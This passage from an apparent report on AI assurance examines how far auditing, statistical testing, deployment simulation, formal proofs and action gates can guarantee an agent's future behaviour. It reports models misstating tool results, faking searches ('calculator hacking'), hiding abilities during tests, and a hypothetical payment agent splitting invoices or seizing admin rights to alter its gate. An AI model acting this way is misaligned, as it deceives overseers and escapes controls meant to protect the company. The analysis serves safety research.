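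Even an excellent internal reading would describe only the model's current weights, and it would no longer apply once the developer trained the model further. An attestation could show that the weights are still the same next month, but a probe measures only the activity that particular inputs produce. If a hidden objective affects the model only in situations the auditor did not try, the probe may miss it. The agent may also acquire new memories, tools and instructions while its weights stay fixed. A clean reading can reasonably make an auditor more confident about the agent's next payment, but it cannot establish that the agent will never make an unapproved one.

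### What a financial auditor may say about a forecast

Clients have long asked financial auditors to check forecasts as well as past results. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's standard for examining forecasts, ISAE 3400, states that the auditor is "not in a position to express an opinion" on whether the projected results will be achieved, because they depend on events that have not yet occurred and may not occur (IAASB, 2021).

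The auditor may give an opinion on whether the company prepared the forecast properly from its stated assumptions. The auditor normally says only that nothing has come to light to suggest that those assumptions are an unreasonable basis for the forecast. The report must also warn that actual results are likely to differ, perhaps materially. If the assumptions are clearly unrealistic, the auditor should refuse the job. Standards for checking forecasts of greenhouse-gas emissions took concepts and wording from ISAE 3400, according to a document that New Zealand's External Reporting Board (XRB) has made available.

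The same handbook also covers internal controls, which resemble the purchasing agent's limits more closely than a profit forecast does. It suggests that an auditor who finds a company's controls effective may need to add that this evaluation is "not relevant to future periods", because conditions may change or people may stop following the procedures. That wording is stricter than it logically needs to be, since a good year is some evidence about the next, but it cautions readers, who tend to treat an auditor's finding as a promise.

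A report on the purchasing agent could follow this approach. The auditor would confirm that last year's records contain no unapproved payment. The company would list its assumptions for next year, for example that the provider will keep the same AI model, nobody will change the gateway, and the mix of suppliers will stay much the same. The auditor would then say whether anything suggests that these assumptions are unreasonable and whether the company's predicted error rate follows from them, but would give no opinion on whether the agent will keep to its limit.

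The IAASB also says that such a forecast should not extend beyond the period for which management has a reasonable basis for its assumptions. That period might be many years for a building on a long lease but only weeks or months for a new product.

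## How far can testing show that failures will be rare?

If a system passes all n tests, and the tests resemble real use, an auditor can be fairly confident that it fails less than about three times in every n uses. Handling a few thousand sample invoices correctly can therefore support the claim that the purchasing agent misdirects fewer than one payment in 1,000. Showing that a failure happens less than once in a billion uses would take about three billion tests, and researchers have found only partial ways around this limit.

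### What a run of clean tests proves

Suppose that the agent mishandles a share p of invoices, and that each test invoice is an independent random draw from the invoices it will meet in use. By the same reasoning as for sampling a data centre's records, it passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher the failure rate, the more surprising a clean run would be. Statisticians usually set the upper limit at the rate that would leave only a 5 percent chance of a clean run:

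(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. "95 percent confidence" means that any failure rate above the limit would produce a run with no failures less than one time in 20. It does not mean that the true rate is 95 percent likely to be below the limit.

After 10,000 clean tests, the limit is 0.03 percent. For a product with ten million uses a day, that is up to 3,000 failures a day. The true number may be much lower, or even zero, but the tests alone cannot show that.

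The 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7 if one test fails and 6.3 if two fail. Suppose the agent makes two errors on 5,000 sample invoices. The observed error rate is 0.04 percent, but the upper limit is 6.3/5,000, or about 0.13 percent. So the company can't yet claim, at this level of confidence, that fewer than one payment in 1,000 will go wrong.

### The chance of a second clean run

A customer may care less about the failure rate than about whether next year will be as clean as last year. Bayesian statistics can answer this, but it needs a prior, meaning a statement of how likely each failure rate seemed before the tests. The simplest prior treats every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. After n clean tests, the probability that the next m uses are all clean is then

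(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

When m equals n, this probability is just over one half, so after 20,000 clean payments, the next 20,000 have only about an even chance of all being clean. After 10,000 clean tests, the chance of getting through ten million uses without a failure is about one in 1,000.

A different prior can give a very different answer. Suppose an engineer thought before testing that there was an even chance that the agent could never fail in this way, and otherwise considered all failure rates equally likely. After 10,000 clean tests, the engineer would be about 99.99 percent sure that it could never fail. The tests would not have ruled out a failure rate of one in a million, but the engineer had already assumed that such tiny rates were very unlikely. An even chance of perfection may be a reasonable assumption for a short program like the payment gateway, whose code people can read,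 but it is hard to justify for a language model.

### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers faced this problem decades ago. Some safety-critical systems had to have a probability of failure below 10⁻⁹ per hour (Littlewood and Strigini, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, 2011). Demonstrating this with 95 percent confidence would take three billion hours of operation without failure, or about 340 years on a thousand computers running at once. Their original paper, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), also gives the Bayesian result that, without prior knowledge, a system must run for a billion hours without failure before we can give it an even chance of running for another billion without failure.

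Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, looked for ways around the problem. They found that extrapolating from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix faults still requires too much testing. Another approach was to have separate teams write several versions of the program. If each of three versions fails once in 1,000 runs and they fail independently, all three fail together only once in a billion runs. A few thousand tests could establish each version's failure rate, but showing that the versions fail independently at such low rates would take about as much testing as before. A company that uses a second language model to check its purchasing agent faces the same difficulty, since models trained on similar text may well make the same mistakes.

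According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but notes that extremely high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest".

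In their 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. About 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which is again 3 divided by the rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years. Estimating the true rate to within 20 percent would require about 96 deaths. If driverless cars had the same death rate as human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

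Evidence accumulates much faster for a popular chatbot than for a fleet of cars. At ten million uses a day, a chatbot reaches three billion uses in 300 days. But those uses come after release, when failures affect real people, and a use counts as failure-free only if someone would have noticed a failure.

### Where the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that the tests are independent. If 10,000 test invoices come from 100 templates, and the agent treats all invoices from the same template alike, the company has in effect run 100 tests. The upper limit is then 3 percent instead of 0.03 percent. Failures in use may also cluster, because a fraudster who finds a false invoice that works will send more like it.

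Language models add another difficulty, because they usually choose their words partly at random. A model that refuses a harmful request may comply when asked again. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6 percent of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer to each, but complied at least once with 74 percent when 10,000 answers to each were sampled.

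Small changes in wording can also affect how likely a model is to fail. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance that Phi-4 would comply rose from about one in a million to 19 percent with the most harmful of the 25 rewordings. That rewording isn't typical, but a deployed model will receive far more than 25 versions of a common question.

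The formula also assumes that the system stays the same. Strictly speaking, the count of clean tests should start again whenever a provider replaces the model or a company changes the model's instructions. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked how often OpenAI's models misbehaved from week to week. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during one model's time in service than from one model to the next. Changes to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this.

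Finally, the tests have to be a fair sample of real use. Developers often choose test prompts because they are difficult, and attackers look for prompts that nobody has tested. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test. A limit on the failure rate calculated from one mix of prompts may be far too low or far too high for another.

### Estimating failures too rare to see

Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed by making the failure more common and then correcting for the change. They alter the model's internal activity so that it complies with harmful requests more often, collect its answers, and weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. This is called importance sampling. For an input c, with x₁ to x_k as the k sampled answers, the estimate is

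estimated risk = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ | c) / q(xᵢ | c)

Here h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, p is the answer's probability under the original model, and q is its probability under the altered one. Suppose the altered model gives one particular harmful answer half the time, and the original gives it once in 10,000. Each appearance counts as p/q, which is 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The answer appears about 250 times in 500 samples, so the average over all 500 is about 0.0001, the original model's true rate. Sampling the original 500 times would probably have produced no harmful answer.

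These estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples while needing 10 to 20 times fewer. But some of the reported risks are as low as five in a trillion, which 10,000 samples cannot confirm. The method also needs the model's weights and relies on another AI model to classify answers as harmful.

A company also needs to know about requests that it has not tested. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the most dangerous requests in a small test set to those likely to turn up in a much larger one. For each request, they measure the probability p that it produces the harmful behaviour, even if no sampled answer has shown it yet. They convert this to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), because extreme-value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that the highest scores follow a straight line:

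ln(1/n) = aψ + b

Here ψ is the score that only one request in n exceeds. The ten highest scores in the test set determine a and b, and extending the line gives the forecast.

For example, suppose the most dangerous of 100 requests succeeds once in 10⁶ attempts, and the most dangerous of 1,000 succeeds once in 10⁴. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If the straight line continues, the exponent falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of requests. The most dangerous of 10,000 requests should then succeed about once in 460 attempts, and the most dangerous of 100,000 about once in 60.

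Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 requests to predict the highest probability of a dangerous answer among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses were much larger. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the requests instead of the ten most dangerous, was too low 72 percent of the time.

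Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but excludes every other way of giving the same instructions. Jones and colleagues also drew the small and large sets from the same source, and never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000. Their forecasts therefore cover the effect of scale, but not of attackers changing their methods.

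Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of rare behaviour without access to a model's weights. They start with random prompts, keep those with the worst responses, generate similar prompts, and repeat. If they keep the worst tenth each time, four rounds reach behaviour with a probability of 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. They used as few as 200 queries to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long answers. But the prompts come from a random procedure based on another model's vocabulary, and the estimates change substantially depending on which model supplies that vocabulary. Eshra and colleagues therefore offer the estimates as a common way to compare models, not as predictions of failure rates in use.

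### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI starts from real use instead. Its method, deployment simulation, builds on the "production evaluations" it described in December 2025. Williams and colleagues take users' conversations with an existing model, remove a reply, and have the unreleased model write a new one. An AI grader checks the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share it flags is the forecast rate after release. Once the model is released, the same grader checks real conversations with it to test the forecast.

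The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, some of the results were as follows.

| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | Rate for the previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
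| Stating facts it had reason to think false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for misstated tool results is impressive, because the rate had tripled. The forecast for the browser trick, which OpenAI calls "calculator hacking", was too low by a factor of 21. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several models. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates for anyone deciding whether to release a model. For GPT-5.4, the forecast was too low in 12 of the 20 categories, and all five errors larger than a factor of two were underestimates.

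Williams and colleagues compared their simulation method with OpenAI's usual tests, which consist of prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Across three releases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by at least a factor of 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them, and the usual tests did so in seven.

The simulation did not clearly beat a much cruder forecast that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the previous model. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but not better overall by the measure that OpenAI had registered in advance. It did better in the 11 categories where rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, where it was closer in eight. Developers most need to predict these larger changes, but they cannot know beforehand which categories will have them.

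The timing also weakens the evidence. OpenAI registered its first forecasts on 6 March, before releasing GPT-5.4, and replaced them on 20 April, after improving the method but before looking at the results. The first forecasts did not do significantly better than either alternative. The revised ones beat the usual tests, but that advantage became marginal when the team later corrected an error, and the team does not treat it as confirmed.

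Most of the largest errors seem to come from how OpenAI reran the conversations. When it replayed GPT-5.4's conversations through the same model, the rates should have matched those in real use, but some were far off. With a perfect replica of the real environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Better engineering could therefore remove much of the error, at least while people keep using the models in similar ways.

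Agents are harder to replay, because what they do next depends on files, websites and other programs. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had another model imitate the tools, using copies of the original code and examples of past responses. In a test on coding tasks from OpenAI's staff, a model asked to tell real runs from simulated ones picked the simulated one as real 49.5 percent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. A company could replay last year's invoices through a new purchasing agent connected to a simulated bank. It would learn how the agent handles last year's fraud, but not what fraudsters will try once they've dealt with the new agent.

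However many conversations testers replay, some failures will be too rare to measure. OpenAI says its experiments with this method could not be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. At ten million messages a day, a failure just below that rate would happen about 50 times daily.

Finding an entirely new kind of misbehaviour takes more examples. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations and found no new kinds. They calculate that this rules out new kinds occurring in more than about 0.003 percent of conversations. At that rate, the sample should contain about 20 examples, and the chance of fewer than ten is only half a percent. The calculation assumes that the search catches every behaviour that appears at least ten times. The main support for that assumption so far is that the same kind of search, run afterwards on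 a simulation of GPT-5.1, would have found calculator hacking.

Outsiders don't have OpenAI's conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. An independent auditor could use WildChat to tell common problems from rare ones, but should be wary of small differences between models.

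### Scoring developers on their predictions

A developer that understands its model should be able to predict how the model will do on tests nobody has run yet. Chan's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, published by the research group GovAI in April 2024, proposed that regulators check this. A regulator would write new tests, describe them to the developer, and ask it to predict, without running them, whether the model will pass each one. If the predictions were little better than chance, the regulator could demand more testing or closer monitoring, or block the release.

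A developer's predictions need to be scored against a good baseline, because if a model passes 95 percent of tests, a developer that always predicts "pass" will be right 95 percent of the time without understanding the model. Chan suggests comparing the developer with independent experts who know only basic facts, such as the model's size. OpenAI similarly used the previous model's rates as a baseline, and the results show that even a crude baseline can be hard to beat.

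Chan also points out that underestimating a dangerous ability usually does more harm than overestimating it. But if regulators penalise only underestimates, developers will learn to exaggerate. He suggests that regulators also judge the reasoning behind each prediction and look for developers that consistently overestimate. He leaves open whether the exercise is worth doing, since a regulator could run more tests instead, and people may be uniformly bad at such predictions.

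Companies could start publishing both estimated and observed failure rates without a regulator. OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 already include estimates of how often the models produce disallowed content in realistic conversations. If OpenAI also published the rates it observed after each release, outsiders could build a record of how accurate its estimates are.

### Can a test show what a model is unable to do?

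Failure rates describe what a model does under given conditions, but a claim that a model can't do something, such as break into a bank's network, also covers conditions that nobody has tried. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one. A model that breaks into a test network can do at least that much, but if it fails, the testers may not have found the right instructions or tools.

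In one test, GPT-4 Turbo had to exploit a common type of software flaw called a buffer overflow, and it succeeded in 5 percent of cases. Another team then gave the same model better scaffolding, meaning the surrounding software that supplies tools and organises its work. It succeeded in 71 percent of cases on the first attempt, and in all of them when allowed several attempts. An upper bound on the model's success rate based on the first result would have been far too low, even though the model hadn't changed.

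Barnett and Thiergart allow for one partial exception. To judge whether criminals could misuse a model, testers need to find only what criminals could find. Testers who are more skilled than the criminals, or who can retrain the model or remove its safeguards, may reasonably conclude that an ability they can't find is out of the criminals' reach. Testers lose this advantage if someone steals the weights, and they may never have had it against a well-funded state. It also doesn't help if the model itself is the threat, because a model might hide an ability during tests or use it better than the testers could.

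Barnett and Thiergart state flatly that tests cannot set upper bounds on ability, but their more cautious claim is easier to defend. They write that a failed test "does not on its own provide strong evidence" that the ability is missing. Failed attempts are still evidence, though not proof, and they count for more when skilled people have tried many approaches.

Later work has made it easier to measure how often a model does something, but it hasn't produced a general upper bound on what a model can do. Angell and colleagues can estimate how often a model will comply with a particular request under fixed settings, but a new tool or a reworded request may change that rate. Williams and colleagues forecast the behaviour of a finished model in familiar conversations, and caution that their results don't show the method would still work if models gained major new abilities to act.

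Evaluators attach conditions to their claims about upper limits. METR, for example, limited its finding about rogue deployments to four companies and one month.

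## Can proofs or built-in limits guarantee future behaviour?

Unlike testing, a mathematical proof can cover every run of a program, including future ones. It holds only while the program, the machine and their surroundings match the description the proof relies on. Engineers can meet this condition for a short program such as the payment gateway, but not yet for a large language model or for the effects of its actions on the world. One way around this is to put a simple barrier between the AI system and the actions that could do harm, and to prove how the barrier behaves.

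### How a proof covers runs that have not happened

We can prove that the payment gateway will never release an order above $10,000 without approval by showing that the statement "every order released so far was either at most $10,000 or approved" always holds. It is true before the first order, because the gateway has released nothing. If it is true after some number of orders, it is still true after the next one, because the gateway releases an order only if it is at most $10,000 or approved. The statement is therefore true after any number of orders.

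Mathematicians call this argument induction. It never refers to a particular order, so it covers next year's orders as well as last year's.

The best-known proof of this kind for a large program concerns seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the innermost part of an operating system and controls which programs may use which memory and devices. In 2009, a team at the Australian research institute NICTA finished a computer-checked proof that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code always follow a written specification. The specification describes what each kernel operation should do, and the proof shows that every step the code can take matches a step the specification allows. By induction, the match holds for every possible run of the kernel, whatever calls other programs make to it. The project took about 20 person-years, including work on the tools.

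The proof assumed that the hardware, the start-up code, 600 lines of assembly code, and the compiler that turns C into machine instructions all worked correctly. Later work removed the compiler assumption for some processors, but the hardware assumption remains. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that attackers have broken formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware. On some memory chips, for example, reading one row of cells very rapidly can change the values in the next row. A proof that assumes memory changes only when a program writes to it does not rule out this kind of attack.

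The proof also shows only that the kernel follows its specification, which could itself be wrong or incomplete. The seL4 team later proved that a suitably configured kernel stops programs from altering or reading each other's data without permission, but this result doesn't cover secrets that leak through the timing of operations. The proof about the gateway has the same weakness on a smaller scale, because it covers single orders but not split invoices.

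### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some writers argue that computability theory makes proofs of AI safety impossible. They usually rely on Rice's theorem, published in 1953, which concerns properties of what a program computes, meaning the outputs it gives for its inputs, rather than how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

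No algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it would ever issue an unapproved payment. Suppose a checker could. For any program Q, we could write a new program that first runs Q without access to the bank and then, if Q finishes, issues an unapproved payment. The new program breaks the rule exactly when Q finishes, so the checker could tell whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

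The theorem rules out a single procedure that decides every case. It still allows a checker that sometimes answers "don't know", and proofs about particular programs. A company can refuse to run any program that comes without a proof, and programmers can design programs so that they are easy to verify, as the seL4 team did.

For a single reply from a language model, the main obstacle is the number of possible inputs rather than the theorem. A model with fixed weights and a maximum input length has a finite number of them, so in principle someone could try them all. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 different inputs of 1,000 tokens, which is far too many to test in practice.

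In *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, Jilk (2016) applies Rice's theorem to agents. He treats an agent as a rule for choosing the next action from everything it has seen and done, and a standard of conduct as a set of acceptable histories. If the standard forbids something but always leaves the agent an acceptable action, no procedure can decide for every agent whether it will always meet the standard. Jilk says this doesn't rule out a proof about a particular agent, such as one that never does anything.

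Proofs about a useful agent are difficult because they take so much work. Jilk notes that developers would have to repeat the proof after every change to the agent's code, and that a proof about a learning agent must cover everything it might learn. He suggests instead using a separate program to check each action the agent proposes. Developers could prove things about this checker once, and the proof would still hold after changes to the agent, as long as the agent can't tamper with the checker and the checker's inputs and outputs keep the same meaning.

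Jilk also concludes that people should stop using the language of certainty about general AI. The theorem alone doesn't support this. His stronger argument is that people care about consequences, and that predicting the consequences of an agent's actions requires models of physics, psychology and society that nobody has.

A more recent paper claims a broader limit. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues that no fixed formal verifier can certify all compliant actions once they are complex enough, however much computing power it has. The Kolmogorov complexity of a record x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x. Here x contains an input, the AI system's output and the policy, and P(x) means that the output complies. Hasan proves that for any sound proof system and any sufficiently large n, the system can't prove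 a statement of the form

P(x) and K(x) > n

If it could, a short program could search through all proofs until it found such a statement, then print x. The program would need little more than fixed instructions and the number n, and even a billion takes only about 30 bits to write down. So x would have a short description, which contradicts K(x) > n.

The theorem is correct, but the difficulty lies entirely in proving K(x) > n, and P(x) may still be provable. Suppose an invoice for $9,200 has a random reference number a million digits long. An ordinary proof system can't prove that the number has no short description, but anyone can check that $9,200 is less than $10,000. So Hasan's corollary, that a verifier must miss some complex but compliant actions, doesn't follow from the theorem. Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each action, much like Gabbay's certificates. That may be good advice,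 but the corollary is an odd reason for it, because if a complex action's compliance were unprovable, there would be no proof to attach.

### A guarantee relative to a model of the world

Dalrymple and his co-authors, who include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, want proofs to cover the effects of AI systems as well as their code. They call the approach Guaranteed Safe AI, and it has three parts:

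- A **world model** describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
- A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, showing that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

For the purchasing agent, the specification might be that the chance of losing more than $100,000 in a year must stay below one in 1,000. The world model would have to describe how suppliers, banks and fraudsters respond to payments. The verifier would then calculate whether the agent, or each payment it proposes, keeps the risk within the limit. People can check the result without understanding the agent's inner workings, or even the proof, because a few hundred lines of trusted code can check a formal proof that took enormous effort to find.

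The guarantee is relative to the world model and the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for what happens if the model may be wrong. If it fails with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved that the system is safe for n steps according to the model, then

P(safe for n steps in the real world) ≥ (1 − ε)^n

If the model of the agent's surroundings fails for at most one payment in 10,000, a proof covering a year of 20,000 payments guarantees only a 14 percent chance that the specification holds all year. Raising this to 99 percent requires a failure rate of about one in two million. The company would need about six million clean tests to establish that rate by testing alone, so the proof doesn't remove the need for evidence about rare failures. The proof can still help if the company has other good reasons to trust the model, as engineers do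 for the physics of a bridge.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a testing tool used by about a million programmers, gave feedback on the 2024 proposal and later criticised it in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024). He argues that a world model only moves the problem, because the developer must then convince people that the world model matches reality. He would rather developers spent the time listing what could go wrong and explaining why it would or wouldn't happen. He also says that even a small language model, with a few billion weights, is far too large for today's verification tools. Treating its rounded numbers as exact would make the calculation easier, but the result would not apply to the real language model.

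Biology shows how much a world model might have to contain. Hatfield-Dodds says that proving a newly made piece of DNA safe for humans would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Other critics similarly object that in 2022, one of the most detailed simulations of a living cell covered 20 minutes in the life of a very simple bacterium, while a virus can take years to show its full effect on a human body. Even a perfect simulation would have to start from accurate data about the particular body.

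Defenders reply that the critics attack an unnecessarily broad goal. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain known pathogens. This would require a reliable way to compare orders with a list, but not a simulation of the human body. However, they also propose a system that would verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below a set limit, and the critics' objection applies fully to that proposal.

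The 2024 paper had already answered the general complaint in three ways. First, the world model can include its own uncertainty, so that a poor model leads to a weak guarantee instead of a false one. This works for uncertainty that the modellers know about. For people, whose behaviour is especially hard to predict, the paper suggests specifying a range of possible behaviour and proving safety for all of it. But if that range includes suppliers who commit fraud, it may be impossible to prove that a purchasing agent will never pay a fraudster unless the agent pays nobody.

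Another answer is that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough to model. This doesn't follow, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a proof of safety has to cover every action the system might take. The paper's last answer is that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because regulators can dispute an explicit assumption, but the assumption may still be false.

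### What ARIA is building

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research for the government, took up the idea in 2024 with a programme called Safeguarded AI. ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. It hoped to offer quantitative safety guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

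The programme has since changed direction. Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, gives two reasons. AI had advanced faster than expected, so ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to building tools that general models can use. It had also become less likely that countries would agree in time to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. ARIA's web page for the programme, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, adds that events had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. ARIA dropped a planned funding round for physical applications and turned first to cybersecurity.

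The programme has £59 million and is due to end in late 2027. It now aims to let large numbers of AI agents produce software and other designs, along with proofs that this work is correct. This goal is more achievable than the original gatekeeper. It is also much closer to seL4, because the proofs concern what AI systems produce and establish little about how the systems themselves will behave. In the call for proposals that closed in July 2026, ARIA asked some teams to build and verify security-critical components, and others to attack them.

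It may be infeasible to prove directly that a neural network will keep a power grid stable. Ammann suggests having an AI system search for a certificate instead, such as a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to every state of the grid. If that number always falls as the grid runs, the grid must settle into its stable state. Finding such a function can be very hard, but checking one is much easier, so people need to trust only the checker and the model of the grid.

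As AI systems take over the search for proofs, mistakes in specifications and assumptions will matter more. Ammann wants tools that help people find these mistakes, for example by showing unexpected cases that a specification allows. She also lists a practical problem that critics had raised, which is how an outsider can know that a proof is about the system actually in use. By mid-2026, one pharmaceutical supply-chain team had interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of their processes, and was working with companies to build and test AI tools.

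### A gate that demands evidence

A barrier that refuses any action that fails its test doesn't need to predict what the agent will try. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes barriers that also check facts about the world. Under this proposal, the agent can plan freely but cannot carry out designated high-risk actions itself.

Suppose the purchasing agent wants to pay an invoice. It declares this to the gate, which issues a random identifier for the request and lists the facts it needs. The warehouse's system attests that the goods have arrived, the bank attests how much the company has already paid on the invoice, and the managers' system attests whether anyone has approved it. Each attestation includes the identifier and an expiry time, and each source signs with its own key. The agent collects the attestations but can't forge them or reuse old ones. The gate checks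 them and applies a fixed rule:

The order may be released only if the goods have arrived and either the total paid, including this order, is at most $10,000 or a manager has approved the invoice.

If anything is missing or out of date, the gate refuses. The gate is an ordinary program with a fixed rule, so engineers could prove that it works as written. They wouldn't need a new proof when the company replaced the model behind the agent. Five cases show what this guarantee does and does not cover.

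| What happens | What the gate does | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The agent splits an $18,000 invoice into two orders, one after the other | Refuses the second, because the total would exceed $10,000 | $9,000 has gone out without approval |
| The agent submits both orders at the same moment | May release both, because each comes with a genuine statement that nothing has been paid | All $18,000 has gone out without approval |
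| A fraudster sends a false invoice for $9,000 | Refuses it, because the warehouse has no delivery | None, unless someone at the warehouse signs for goods that never came |
| A thief has taken over a real supplier's bank account | Releases the payment | The thief keeps the money |
| The agent pays every genuine invoice on the day it arrives | Releases the payments | The company can't pay wages |

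In the second case, a fact changes between the check and the action, which is a general problem that Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges. Short expiry times narrow the gap but don't close it. The company could close this particular gap by having the gate count orders still in progress. In the last two cases, the gate works correctly and every attested fact is true. The harm comes from permitted payments, and the proof doesn't cover their consequences.

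Like the completeness of a log, the guarantee also depends on the gate being the only way to move money. An agent that gains administrator rights over the gate's computer can change the rule. Agents gained such rights over other systems during the Hugging Face incident, so the gate and its signing keys have to be somewhere the agent can't reach. Even then, an agent could pursue a harmful goal through steps that each satisfy the rule. Salfeld-Nebgen compares this to a doctor who writes a procedurally correct prescription for an illegitimate purpose.

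### Guards that do not rely on AI

How much a barrier can guarantee depends on how it gets information about the world. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, distinguish barriers that engineers can check by conventional means from barriers that rely on AI. They give the example of a drone that is safe as long as it stays within a set block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can locate the drone, and a conventional guidance system can take over if the drone reaches the edge, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the AI that flies it.

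A self-driving car is harder to guard. Ordinary software can calculate whether a manoeuvre would hit a pedestrian, but usually only a machine-learned vision system can locate the pedestrians. If that system misses one, the guard can allow a dangerous manoeuvre. An emergency brake with simpler sensors helps with collisions ahead, but there are many other kinds of accident. Bloomfield and Rushby cite an American study that sorted 5.9 million accidents into 37 categories. Changing the task is sometimes easier. A driverless shuttle bus on an isolated track, for instance, doesn't need to recognise pedestrians and other traffic.

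The purchasing company faces a similar choice. If the gate reads the amount from a fixed field in the payment order, its check needs no AI. If the gate uses a language model to read the amount from a scanned invoice, or to judge from a photograph whether the chairs have arrived, the gate can make the same kinds of mistakes as the agent.

Simple guards also make testing more informative. Bloomfield and Rushby report that if proofs and analysis have made engineers 95 percent confident that a program contains no faults, n hours of testing without failure make another 10n failure-free hours likely. Without that prior confidence, n hours give only an even chance of another n. A first year of service totalling 100,000 hours would therefore need about 10,000 hours of testing, and experience from that year could support the next if conditions stay similar. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such prior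 confidence infeasible for most AI components, and call proposals for Guaranteed Safe AI speculative.

### Chips that enforce rules

Attestation can show what a chip has run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes chips that could also block certain workloads. ARIA commissioned the report, and two of its four authors, Ammann and Dalrymple, have directed Safeguarded AI.

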